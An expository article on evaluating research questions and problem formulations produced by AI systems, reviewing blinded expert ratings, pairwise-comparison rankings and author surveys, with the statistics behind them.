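# Measuring the Quality of Research Questions and Problem Formulations Produced by AI Systems

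## What a problem formulation is and what measuring its quality requires

A problem formulation states what a piece of research sets out to find, and is written before anyone proposes a method. It consists of a question, the assumptions behind it, its scope, and a test of whether it has been answered. Scientists write problem formulations in grant applications and in the opening pages of papers. AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) now write them too. A typical system reads a set of papers, names an open question, and drafts experiments that might answer it.

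The rest of a project depends on that question. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaIdeaBench* that a fluent but empty plan still uses up computing time, money and reviewers' attention, and that systems that later run experiments and write papers cannot repair a weak question. Researchers disagree about how to tell a weak question from a good one, partly because of vocabulary. Most studies score a research idea as a whole, question and method together, so a high score does not show which part accounts for it.

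### From a topic to an idea

"Language models that state false answers with confidence" is only a topic, because it names an area of study without specifying what would count as finishing the work.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) defines a gap as an unanswered question, an unresolved disagreement or an untested assumption in the literature on a topic. As a hypothetical example, there would be a gap if some studies counted a model's confident false answers and others looked for signs of uncertainty inside the model, but none looked for those signs when the model's wording showed no doubt.

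The research question puts that gap in a form that can be investigated: when a model states a false answer without hedging, does its internal state contain information that would mark the answer as doubtful? This wording leaves both the method and the answer open, and a clear "no" would be as useful as a clear "yes".

A problem formulation makes the question precise. It might define a confident answer as one without hedging words, and restrict the study to short factual questions with one checkable answer and to models whose internals researchers can inspect. It might assume that wrong answers come from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the question. It might also define success as showing whether the internal state separates true confident answers from false ones, by a margin fixed in advance, on questions not used to develop the measurement.

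A research idea adds a method to the problem formulation. One group might train a small classifier on the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict which answers are false. Another might alter the activations and check whether the answers change. The second approach could succeed and the first fail, even though both start from the same problem formulation.

Other writers break problem formulation down differently. *The Craft of Research*, a standard guide to academic writing, moves from topic to question and only then to problem. Ruffer (2009), in *Identifying an International and Area Studies (IAS) research problem*, repeats the guide's test for that last step, which is whether leaving the question unanswered has consequences. Brandeis University Writing Center's *Articulating Your Research Topic* (2020) condenses the guide's sequence into a sentence in which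 students fill in what they are working on, what they want to find out, and what it will help a reader understand. In health research, Alfuth, Klemp and colleagues (2025), in *SQUARE-IT*, put the problem before the question and criticize the literature for often failing to distinguish the two clearly. They argue that a researcher who goes straight from topic to question may end up with a question that has no bearing on the field's problems.

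Both camps require a reason to care about the problem, and that requirement matters more than the order. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) define formulating a problem to include identifying a question, delimiting its scope and explaining why resolving it would be consequential. They count a problem as AI-originated only if people gave the system no more than broad guidance about the field, and the system then picked out a question and explained its novelty and significance before anyone selected it for study. Restating a person's problem or producing a close variant does not qualify. This standard is demanding but useful, because when an experimenter gives a system a well-chosen narrow topic, the quality of the resulting question partly reflects the experimenter's choice.

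Separating question from method requires only that one can write down the question a method answers and judge whether it was worth answering. It is fair to object that the two sometimes arise together. According to *CROSSROADS—Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, people solving problems informally often discover a need and its solution together, without having had the problem in mind beforehand. Plenty of research probably starts this way, when someone has a new tool and looks for a use for it, but one can still write down and judge the question afterwards.

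### The qualities a formulation can have

Checklists for research questions are older than large language models. The best known in medicine, FINER, comes from the textbook *Designing Clinical Research* (Hulley, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) and requires a question to be feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. Evaluators have since applied FINER to questions that a language model helped to write, but *Large language model-assisted research question development in public health* replaces "interesting" with "innovation", so FINER scores from different studies may not measure the same thing. For AI-written formulations, the qualities that matter most are novelty, significance, feasibility, well-posedness and scope.

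Zhou and colleagues score the novelty of the problem (a new question or a newly noticed failure) separately from the novelty of the method, setting and insight. To check their scoring, they had a language model sort reviewers' comments on 600 papers from three large machine learning conferences. Reviewers had commented on the novelty of the method for 574 papers and on the novelty of the problem for only 297. If reviewers of AI-written ideas do the same, and there is no obvious reason why they would not, then a novelty rating for a complete idea is mostly a rating of its method.

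Significance is how much difference an answer would make, to other researchers or to anyone else. Feasibility is whether somebody could obtain the answer with the means at hand, so it depends on who is asking. Zhou and colleagues specify those means by giving each system a budget of four GPUs (the processors that run AI models), 200 hours of GPU time, $200 for access to commercial models, eight weeks and 40 hours of human labelling. Without such a budget, reviewers have to guess what is feasible, and scientists guess badly even about their own work. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, observes that a typical project takes years even if it seems doable in months.

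A well-posed problem has enough structure that people can study it and recognise an answer when they have one. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* gives the example of finding a small-molecule drug that, at a stated concentration, inhibits a given enzyme by at least 50 percent. Few problems are this well defined. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) give separate credit to a formulation that openly lists what it leaves undefined, which seems the right way to treat less well-defined problems.

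A research question can be too broad or too narrow. "Why do language models make mistakes?" is too broad for any single study. At the narrow end, Sinhahajari and colleagues describe questions as source-bound when they stay so close to one earlier paper, dataset or metric that answering them leads to no further research.

These qualities can conflict. The question of how often a particular model misnames the capital of a country is well posed and easy to answer, but hardly anybody needs the answer. Learning which training documents led a leading model to each of its false beliefs would matter a great deal, but it might require retraining the model many times. The question of whether models make more errors when a question ends in two question marks may well be novel, but it probably matters little. Gu and Krenn (2026) add in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and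 LLMs* that an idea can be important yet obvious, or interesting yet impractical for now. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes a further conflict created by competition between scientists, in which it is easier to be first in a small niche but fewer colleagues are there to notice.

A single overall score hides all of this. Zhou and colleagues ran eight idea-writing systems on the same underlying language model. The proposals scored close to the maximum for validity and feasibility, but none of the eight systems averaged above 1.87 out of 5 for novelty of setting. A language model gave these scores, and there are no human ratings to check the ones for validity and feasibility, so those near-perfect scores may partly reflect lenient scoring. Even so, the gap is large enough that an average would be misleading.

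### Three moments at which to measure

People can judge a question when someone first states it, after someone has worked on it, or years later.

Judging a question before the research begins takes little time and money, and if reviewers see only the question, the method can't influence their judgment. But their judgment is a prediction. Gu and Krenn, who collected ratings of AI-written ideas from research group leaders, treat a rating of "interesting" as an early signal that an idea deserves further thought, and caution that the scientist who gave the rating would not necessarily pursue the idea.

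After someone carries out the work, reviewers can examine the results and may see problems that were not visible on paper. But the results also depend on the method, how well the worker applied it, and luck. Researchers at Stanford University have compared human and AI ideas both before and after the work was done.

Some years after a question is posed, one can see whether anyone answered it and whether the answer changed what others did. This measure is the closest to what people want from a good question, but it is also the most contaminated, because funding, fashion and the authors' fame have had time to affect the outcome. Many questions have no outcome to record because nobody took them up, which may mean that the question was poor or just that nobody read it.

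A 1960s study of art students shows the appeal and the weakness of judging problem formulation by long-term outcomes. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* traces the term "problem finding" to this study, by the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that five professors rated the students' pictures, hung without names, and gave higher marks for creativity to students who had spent their time formulating a visual problem. Five years after graduation, Csikszentmihalyi traced all 31 students. About half had given up art, and the successful ones were those who had worked in the problem-finding style. This retelling is suspiciously neat for 31 careers. Even if it is accurate, the study links a way of working to later success and does not measure the quality of any particular problem.

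### Some statistical terms

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result with other raters or at another time. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, because two reviewers who each approve 80 percent of ideas at random will still agree on 68 percent of them.

Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. If reviewers all reward polished English, their scores will agree closely and so be reliable, but they will be a poor measure of how good the research questions are.

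Blinding means not telling reviewers whether a human or an AI produced an item. It guards against prejudice for or against AI, as long as the writing style does not reveal the item's origin.

The unit of analysis is what counts as one data point in a statistical test. If three reviewers each score the same 50 ideas, the study has 150 reviews, but reviews of the same idea tend to resemble one another. An analyst who treats the reviews as 150 independent observations will be too confident in the result.

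Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relation) to +1 (they rise together). It does not show that one causes the other, since well-known authors, for example, might attract both high ratings and many citations. Noise in either quantity pulls the correlation toward zero, so a weak correlation between ratings and later success may reflect poor ratings or a poor measure of success.

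A difference is statistically significant if, when no real difference exists, chance alone would produce one that large less than a set percentage of the time, usually 5 percent. Significance in this sense does not mean importance, and Alfuth and colleagues warn clinicians against confusing it with relevance to patients. A non-significant result also does not show that two groups are equal, especially in a small study.

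### Why one outcome cannot settle the matter

Judging research questions by their outcomes can rank a dull question above a good one. A team studying the question about false answers and internal signs of doubt may train its classifier on too few examples, find nothing, and conclude that there was nothing to find, which makes a good question look unproductive. A team studying the dull question about capital cities may build such a careful measuring tool that hundreds of others adopt it.

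A rough model shows what it would take to do better. Treat the outcome of a project as a sum:

outcome = question + method + worker + luck

A single project gives only one number from which to estimate four unknowns. If several teams independently study the same question, each with its own method, averaging their results partly cancels the last three terms, and the variance these terms add to the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of teams.

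*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020) reports an experiment of nearly this form. Fifteen teams independently designed studies of the same five questions about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition, and the organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the studies. For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the question with the narrowest spread, estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. Someone who saw only one team's study could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

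Almost none of the spread in results came from the teams' skill, while a considerable part came from the hypothesis being tested. So the question does affect the results, and enough independent attempts can reveal that effect. Other scientists' forecasts also correlated with the results, which is some evidence that judgments made before the work are informative.

This is only partly encouraging. The experiment measured the size of an effect, but a question can be excellent even when the true effect is zero. Such psychology studies are also easy to repeat, whereas few laboratories would run the same machine learning project fifteen times to grade the question behind it. The sum is also too simple, because some questions suit some methods better than others, and averaging does not remove a weakness that every team shares. If the tools for reading a model's internal state are not yet good enough,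 all fifteen teams could fail on the question about false answers.

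## Blinded expert ratings: the 2024 Stanford comparison of human and AI ideas

Having fifteen teams work on the same question is rarely practical, so researchers usually evaluate AI-written ideas by asking experts to read and score them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did this with 104 researchers, when most evaluations relied on a few reviewers or on a language model as judge. Their blinded reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than ideas by human experts.

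The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores don't measure what AI can do now. Researchers still use the study's design and data, however. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes an automatic novelty scorer checked against 98 of the Stanford ideas and their expert ratings.

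### How the comparison worked

Si and colleagues restricted the study to prompting, which means wording the instructions to a language model so that it does a task better, without changing the model. Prompting projects need little computing power, and a few have been very influential. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The study used seven topics from conferences' calls for papers: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each human writer chose a topic, and the AI system then generated an idea on the same one. Without this matching, the scores might have reflected differences in the topics that people and AI systems prefer. For instance, if language models favor conventional subjects, reviewers might have found their ideas dull for that reason alone.

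Forty-nine researchers, most of them PhD students, wrote one idea each. They had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average, and agreed not to use AI tools. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest received another $1,000. The organisers excluded a fiftieth person's submission because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract.

The human participants and the AI system filled in the same template: a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases, and a fallback plan in case the method failed. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one academic style, with instructions to change only wording and formatting. Chenglei Si, the first author, checked that every human proposal's content had been preserved. He explained in *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive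 Revolution, that ungrammatical or chatty sentences would otherwise have revealed which ideas were human. In a small test after the rewriting, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

Reviewers saw three sets of 49 ideas:

- **Human ideas**, written by the 49 researchers.
- **AI ideas**, which the AI system itself had ranked highest.
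- **Reranked AI ideas**, which Si picked by hand from the same system's output without looking at its ranking.

The reranked set was meant to show how good the system's best ideas were when someone more competent than the system chose them. Of the 49 ideas Si chose, the system had also chosen 17 (18 by the paper's per-topic count), so the two AI sets are not independent.

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews. Nearly all had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, and 24 had also written an idea for the study. Each reviewer assessed two to seven ideas on topics they chose, including at least one human idea and one AI idea, and none from their own institution. Each idea had two to four reviewers.

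The reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, and wrote a short justification for each score. The form defined the scores. For novelty, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. Reviewers earned $25 per review and spent 32 minutes on a typical one. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to show why a method was not new.

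### How the AI system produced its ideas

Given a topic, Claude searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, by keyword and by following references, and collected up to 120 papers. It then scored each paper on its relevance, whether it reported computational experiments, and how likely it was to inspire new projects.

Next it wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas on the topic, because Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction to be good and wanted a large pool to choose from. Its prompt contained six sample ideas that the researchers had condensed from published papers, along with the titles of all the ideas so far and a request not to repeat them. Half the time, the prompt also included the titles and abstracts of ten papers picked at random from the 20 highest-scoring ones.

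Claude often repeated itself. The researchers converted each idea into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and discarded any idea whose similarity to another exceeded 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. About 5 percent remained, or about 200 ideas per topic, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as Claude generated more. The true number may be lower, because some similar ideas passed the filter. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have a model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from their distribution, but they counted as two ideas because their similarity was 0.77. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not say whether the limit came from the topics or the model, since he had tried only simple ways of increasing variety.

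Claude expanded the surviving seeds into full proposals. A filter then removed about 1 percent of them because they matched a published paper, needed more resources than an academic laboratory has, or contained contradictions.

Language models were poor at predicting the scores of papers directly, but they did better at comparing two papers. When the researchers showed Claude pairs of submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, it identified the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. They therefore chose among the proposals by running a Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess. Claude compared each proposal with five others, one at a time, each with a similar number of wins so far, and the proposal it preferred earned a point. No proposal was eliminated, so two good ideas that were compared early could both still finish near the top.

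As a check, the researchers ran the same tournament on 1,200 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had given the ten top-ranked papers an average score of 6.42 and the ten bottom-ranked papers 4.69. But these papers reported finished research, and turning them back into proposals may not remove the benefit of hindsight. On the study's own ideas, the ranker did little better than chance at predicting the experts' scores.

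### The results, counted three ways

Because some reviews cover the same idea or come from the same person, Si and colleagues analysed them in three ways. The simplest treats every review as a separate data point and gives average novelty scores of 5.64 for AI ideas and 4.84 for human ideas. Averaging the reviews of each idea first, which leaves 49 data points per set, gives 5.62 for AI ideas and 4.86 for human ideas.

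Neither analysis accounts for reviewers who are unusually harsh or generous. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that some reviewers might hate prompting and give everything a 2 or 3, which would distort the result if they got more ideas of one kind. The remaining analysis treats each reviewer as a data point and subtracts their average score for human ideas from their average score for AI ideas. Among the 70 reviewers who had seen both, AI ideas scored an average of 0.94 points higher on novelty.

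The table gives the AI ideas' lead over the human ideas in points. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive when running many tests.

| Score | AI, by review | AI, by idea | AI, by reviewer | Reranked AI, by review | Reranked AI, by idea | Reranked AI, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.80* | +0.76* | +0.94* | +0.97* | +0.92* | +0.86* |
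| Excitement | +0.64* | +0.62 | +0.73* | +0.91* | +0.89* | +0.87* |
| Feasibility | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.34 | +0.38 | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.47 | +0.39 |
| Overall | +0.17 | +0.14 | +0.24 | +0.66* | +0.63 | +0.66* |

According to Si, he and his advisers had agreed not to draw any conclusion that failed any of the three tests. For the AI ideas, only the lead in novelty passes all three. The lead in excitement fails when each idea is the unit of analysis. It is almost the same size in that test, but less certain because the test has only 49 ideas per set to work with, instead of more than 100 reviews. For the reranked AI ideas, excitement also passes all three tests, and the overall score narrowly fails to.

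Si and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between topics, reviewers and ideas at once. In this model, the AI ideas led in novelty by 0.76 points with a standard error of 0.33, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lead is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to large.

One way to judge the size of the lead is to divide it by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. Counting by review, this is about 1.78 points for novelty:

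(5.64 − 4.84) / 1.78 ≈ 0.45

If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random review of an AI idea gives a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea is

Φ(0.45 / √2) ≈ 0.62

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and a tie counts as half a win. In other words, the AI score wins about 62 percent of the time, and the human score wins the other 38 percent. With averages per idea, the lead is about 0.57 standard deviations and the AI idea wins about 66 percent of the time, because averaging removes some of the disagreement between reviewers.

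The scores were also low in absolute terms. Neither the human ideas nor the AI ideas averaged a 6 for novelty, the point at which an idea is probably new enough for a paper. On the overall scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold of a major conference and 6 is just above it. The human ideas averaged 4.68, the AI ideas 4.85 and the reranked ideas 5.34. On average, then, these reviewers would have rejected all three sets, including the AI ideas they rated as more novel than the experts' ideas.

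The best ideas matter more than the average if one can pick them out. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI system. Two of the three sets consisted of AI ideas, however, so six or seven of the top ten would be expected to come from AI even if origin made no difference. The top scores also depend heavily on luck, because only two to four people rated each idea.

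Feasibility did not differ significantly in any of the analyses. Si and colleagues describe the AI ideas in their abstract as slightly weaker on feasibility, which matches the direction of the scores, but they acknowledge that their study was too small to establish a difference.

### What the reviewers rewarded

Reviewers' overall scores correlated most strongly with their scores for excitement (0.854), followed by novelty (0.725) and expected effectiveness (0.642). Their feasibility scores, which rated whether a PhD student could finish the project in one or two months, were almost unrelated to their overall scores (0.097).

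Some reviewers' general generosity or harshness may explain part of the higher correlations, but it is probably not the main explanation, because it should have affected the feasibility scores too. Reviewers also saw differences in feasibility, with scores that ran from 1 to 10 and varied at least as much as the others. They seem to have judged the proposals much as they would judge conference papers, where the work is already done and feasibility no longer matters. This approach suits unexecuted ideas poorly because their feasibility is still in question.

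The AI ideas scored lower overall than expected from their novelty scores. Across the study, an extra point of novelty went with roughly 0.7 of an extra point overall, so the AI ideas' 0.8-point lead in novelty should have come with an overall lead of nearly 0.6. Their actual lead was 0.17, so something else about them apparently lowered reviewers' overall scores.

Si and colleagues had Claude sort the reviewers' written comments into groups, then checked the groups by hand. Reviewers complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets, left out obvious existing methods to compare against, made unrealistic assumptions, or gave no good reason why the method should work. One proposal called for fine-tuning BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, even though the AI system had been told to consider feasibility. A reviewer of another proposal wondered how to compute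 the weighted sum in a step named "Constellation Formation".

Reviewers criticized human ideas for staying closer than AI ideas to existing research and to the field's usual problems and datasets, and for often going only a small step beyond a known technique. One reviewer did not expect a groundbreaking finding from a human idea but thought it would probably work.

### Was the comparison fair?

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had one. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on in the past. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the human ideas were therefore roughly median work, and they planned a further comparison with papers accepted at a 2024 conference. However, people work only on ideas they already think are worthwhile, so the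 median of those ideas is a higher standard than it seems.

The AI ideas, by contrast, were heavily selected. On factuality, the most popular topic, reviewers saw the 11 top-ranked ideas out of about 200 distinct ones, and on mathematics they saw only four. Unlike a person, a machine can write thousands of ideas and discard nearly all of them, so it is reasonable to compare its top-ranked ideas with human ones. But this comparison does not show that a typical idea from Claude was more novel than a typical idea from a PhD student.

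The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. By the same calculation as for novelty, a random AI proposal would be longer than a random human one about 80 percent of the time, so length separated the two groups better than the novelty scores did. The statistical model accounts for topics, reviewers and ideas but not for length, which could have raised the AI ideas' scores by making them look more thoroughly worked out, or lowered them by giving reviewers more to object to. The experts in the small guessing test evidently didn't use length to spot the AI ideas, which is mildly reassuring.

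A subtler worry is that a language model may be good at sounding novel. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution raised this, Si said he had not fully ruled it out, since some novel-sounding words might have survived the rewriting. Some almost certainly did, because the rewriting instructions forbade changing the names of methods, and Claude tended to use names such as "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition". Removing the names would have been easy and would have made the novelty ratings more convincing.

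The AI ideas' lead in novelty does not depend on Si's reranking, because it also appears in the set that Claude ranked without him. Si chose the reranked ideas alone, and the paper discloses that he had expected AI to do better while his two coauthors expected no difference. But the reviewers were blinded, so his expectations could affect only which AI ideas they saw. His choices matter more for the reranked ideas' other gains. Their average overall score was 0.49 points above that of the ideas Claude chose, almost three times the gap between Claude's choices and the human ideas. The reranked scores partly reflect Si's judgment, so they do not show what AI could do alone.

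The study covers only prompting, one topic within natural language processing. Si and colleagues say they chose it because other researchers could later carry out the ideas quickly and cheaply, and that the procedure should transfer to other fields even if the results do not. That seems right. The results may not transfer because a prompting method consists of text, so a language model can compose a plausible one from what it has read, without knowing how a laboratory instrument behaves or what a dataset contains. The reviewers were also a fairly narrow group. All participants were in the United States, and 25 of the 79 reviewers were at Stanford.

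Finally, reviewers had to guess how projects would turn out, and they agreed only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Si and colleagues conceded that ideas that sound exciting may fail, and proposed having researchers carry out the projects. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, and human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on many of the measures.

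### The problem had no score of its own

One field of the template asked writers to define their problem and explain why it was interesting and important, but the review form had no score for the problem statement. Reviewers scored the novelty of the whole idea and its expected effectiveness, meaning how likely the method was to beat existing ones. A research question without a proposed method could not receive an effectiveness score. The study therefore compares whole ideas, and the 0.8-point lead in novelty may come from the problems, the methods or both. Judging by Zhou and colleagues' count of conference reviewers' comments, the methods are the more likely source.

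The design also left little room for anyone to formulate a problem. Each topic description supplied a problem and a type of solution, such as "novel prompting methods" to reduce the false statements that language models make. Si and colleagues excluded analysis papers, which investigate a question without proposing a new method, because they considered evaluating them very subjective. The template includes an analysis paper only as a fallback if the method doesn't work.

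The sample proposal given to both the human writers and the AI system had the same slant. Its problem statement is a single sentence describing plausible but false statements by language models as an unsolved issue, and most of the rest covers the method and experiments. The title was supposed to state the main research question, but the sample title is a claim that a particular method works. Tian and Narayanan count a problem as AI-originated only if the AI received no more than broad guidance, and few if any of the problems in this study would meet that standard.

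One pair of proposals on uncertainty shows how a good question can go uncredited. The human proposal, "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers", is about measuring a model's confidence in a long answer such as an essay or a program. It would split the answer into parts, estimate the confidence in each and combine the estimates. In the AI proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a model solves a problem in several ways and checks how far the solutions support one another. A graph of these relations then gives a measure of confidence. Si told The Cognitive Revolution that this graph-based idea was one of his favorites.

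Reviewers gave both proposals a 6 for novelty. One reviewer of the human proposal liked its focus on long answers and called that setting novel, but gave it a 5 overall because the method was a straightforward extension of existing work. The human proposal's two reviewers gave it an average overall score of 5.5. The AI proposal averaged 6 overall, and one of its reviewers said it identified a good research question.

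On the problem formulation alone, the human proposal is arguably better. It names a setting where existing confidence measures may fail and gives the wide variation in the length of long answers as the reason. The AI proposal's problem statement says that existing measures may miss "nuanced semantic uncertainties", but does not explain how anyone would recognise a measure that caught them.

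## Expert judgements in other fields and in other forms

The Stanford finding that experts rate AI ideas as more novel than human ones comes from a study of one narrow topic in which strangers scored each idea out of 10. Other researchers have varied the field, the judges and the form of the judgement. Their results are hard to compare with Stanford's because only some of them evaluated AI ideas alongside human ones, and fewer asked about novelty.

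### Choosing between two proposals

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 105 computer science researchers which of two proposals was better, so they didn't have to decide what a score such as 6 out of 10 means. They cast more than 6,000 votes on proposals from 24 AI systems. Fourteen of the systems were plain language models, and ten were agents, which take a model through several steps of drafting and criticism. The study included no human proposals.

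For each task, the organisers picked a published paper and gave every system the titles and abstracts of the works cited in it, but not the paper itself. The systems had to find a gap in the research on this list and propose a method to fill it, without searching for other work. An expert on the topic then compared two of the proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality, without knowing which systems had written them. On each criterion, the expert could choose a winner, call a tie or reject both.

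To turn the votes into a ranking, Chen and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength *s* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

They chose the strengths that made the actual votes most likely, counting a tie or a double rejection as half a win for each side. Then they converted the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead normally means odds of ten to one. GPT-5.1 came first for overall quality with 1,294 points and DeepSeek V3.2 came seventh with 1,100, so GPT-5.1 should win about 75 percent of their contests. The 276 possible pairings had only a little over 20 votes each, but the strength estimates also use indirect evidence, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A probably beats C.

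Experts often disagreed about individual pairs. When two or more judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8 percent of the time and on novelty 54.4 percent, where chance would give about 50. The paper also reports values near 0.60 for Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values are hard to reconcile with the percentages, because an alpha of 0.60 would require about 80 percent agreement if the two answers were equally common. The raw percentages are probably more reliable.

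The ranking was nevertheless very stable. Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times, each time using a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the original. When they left out one research area at a time, the correlation was 0.998.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose each expert has a 60 percent chance of preferring system A's proposal in any comparison. Two experts who vote independently will agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of cases, which is hardly better than tossing coins. After 500 votes, roughly the number each system received, A's share of the wins has a standard error of

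√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A share of 60 percent is then more than four standard errors above an even split, so A is almost certainly better than its average opponent in the experts' eyes. The ranking can therefore be a good guide to which system to use and a single vote still be a poor guide to which idea to pursue.

Averaging experts' votes does not remove a preference they all share, and they may share a preference for longer proposals. Between systems of similar strength, the longer proposal won 55.8 percent of the votes on overall quality. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.84, so length affects the order far more than the choice of experts does. The adjustment may go too far, because a proposal can be longer for good reasons, such as a worked-out experiment. But the systems at the bottom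 of the ranking often wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal, and some of their low rating may be due to this brevity rather than poor ideas.

The votes are also a weak measure of problem formulation. Experts judged novelty by which response "proposes a method with greater uniqueness and substantive depth", and only the question on significance asked about the importance of the problem. Experts declared ties most often on significance, at 19 percent compared with 11 percent for overall quality. Across the 24 systems, ratings on the five criteria all correlated with one another above 0.95. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a general reasoning ability that helps on every criterion. It could equally be a halo effect, in which experts who like a proposal rate it higher on every criterion.

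In small pilots, four biologists and four physicists compared proposals from four of the systems. As in computer science, GPT-5.1 came first and GPT-4o last in both fields. Agreement between experts was again low, at 54 and 56 percent.

### What a choice leaves out

Pairwise choice removes the effect of harsh and generous reviewers, because the same person judges both ideas. Even so, the 56.8 percent agreement is almost the same as the 56.1 percent that Si and colleagues found with scores at Stanford. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different ideas and calculations. But it suggests that experts disagree mainly about what makes an idea good, which pairwise choice doesn't resolve.

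A choice between two proposals also doesn't show how good either one is, so a system can top a ranking in which every idea is mediocre. The option to reject both proposals could have helped identify weak ideas, but the main ranking counts a double rejection the same as a tie between two excellent ideas. When Chen and colleagues treated double rejections separately, the order barely changed.

Absolute scores can show that the overall quality is low. Gu and Krenn invited 267 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, and 110 took part, nearly all of them natural scientists. Each received up to 48 project suggestions that GPT-4 had written for them, based on their own recent papers and those of an unnamed colleague. The leaders rated 4,451 suggestions for interest from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.40. The most common was 1, given to 37 percent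 of suggestions, while 25 percent received a 4 or a 5. A tournament among the same suggestions would have identified a winner without showing that the typical suggestion was of little interest to the researcher who rated it.

Some people score more generously than others. Comparing only scores from the same person removes this difference while keeping the scores. The Stanford by-reviewer analysis and the largest survey of scientists on AI-written hypotheses both do this.

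### Judges with a stake in the topic

For that survey, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, contacted scientists who had written recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle, some factual background and the scientists' own hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers discarded cases where the puzzle or background revealed the hypotheses, then had 26 AI models propose their own. Each scientist rated five of the AI-generated hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to adopt them.

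Of 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, though they may have differed in their attitude to it. They had to consent to the use of their papers in AI models, so they presumably knew that AI had generated the hypotheses. They did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison.

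Authors judged an AI hypothesis partly by how close it was to their own, which Bao and colleagues measured by the similarity of the hypotheses' embeddings. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, authors rated the AI hypothesis about 0.3 points lower on novelty and about 0.3 points higher on probability. They were also more willing to adopt closer hypotheses, even after the analysis accounted for their quality ratings.

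This could be vanity, but the authors may also have had good reason to think that a hypothesis similar to their own was true, since they had already written their papers and often knew how their own hypotheses had turned out. Gu and Krenn found a related pattern. Group leaders were less interested in a project the further the proposed colleague's work was from their own. Gu and Krenn note that their data cannot show whether this reflects a dislike of interdisciplinary work or a preference for familiar subjects.

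People with a stake in a topic also seem to value different qualities in an idea than people without one. When an author rated one hypothesis a point higher for probability, their willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores, by contrast, rose strongly with novelty and hardly at all with feasibility. The fields and statistics differ, but the contrast may arise because a scientist who adopts an idea can lose a year if it fails, a risk the reviewers don't face. If so, ratings from strangers overstate how much the novelty of AI ideas would matter to the people who might use them.

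The best argument for asking authors to judge ideas is that they know their topic better than any outside reviewer, but their judgements of novelty are hard to interpret. An idea may be new to the author but already known in a neighbouring field, or it may seem old because the author considered it years ago and never published it.

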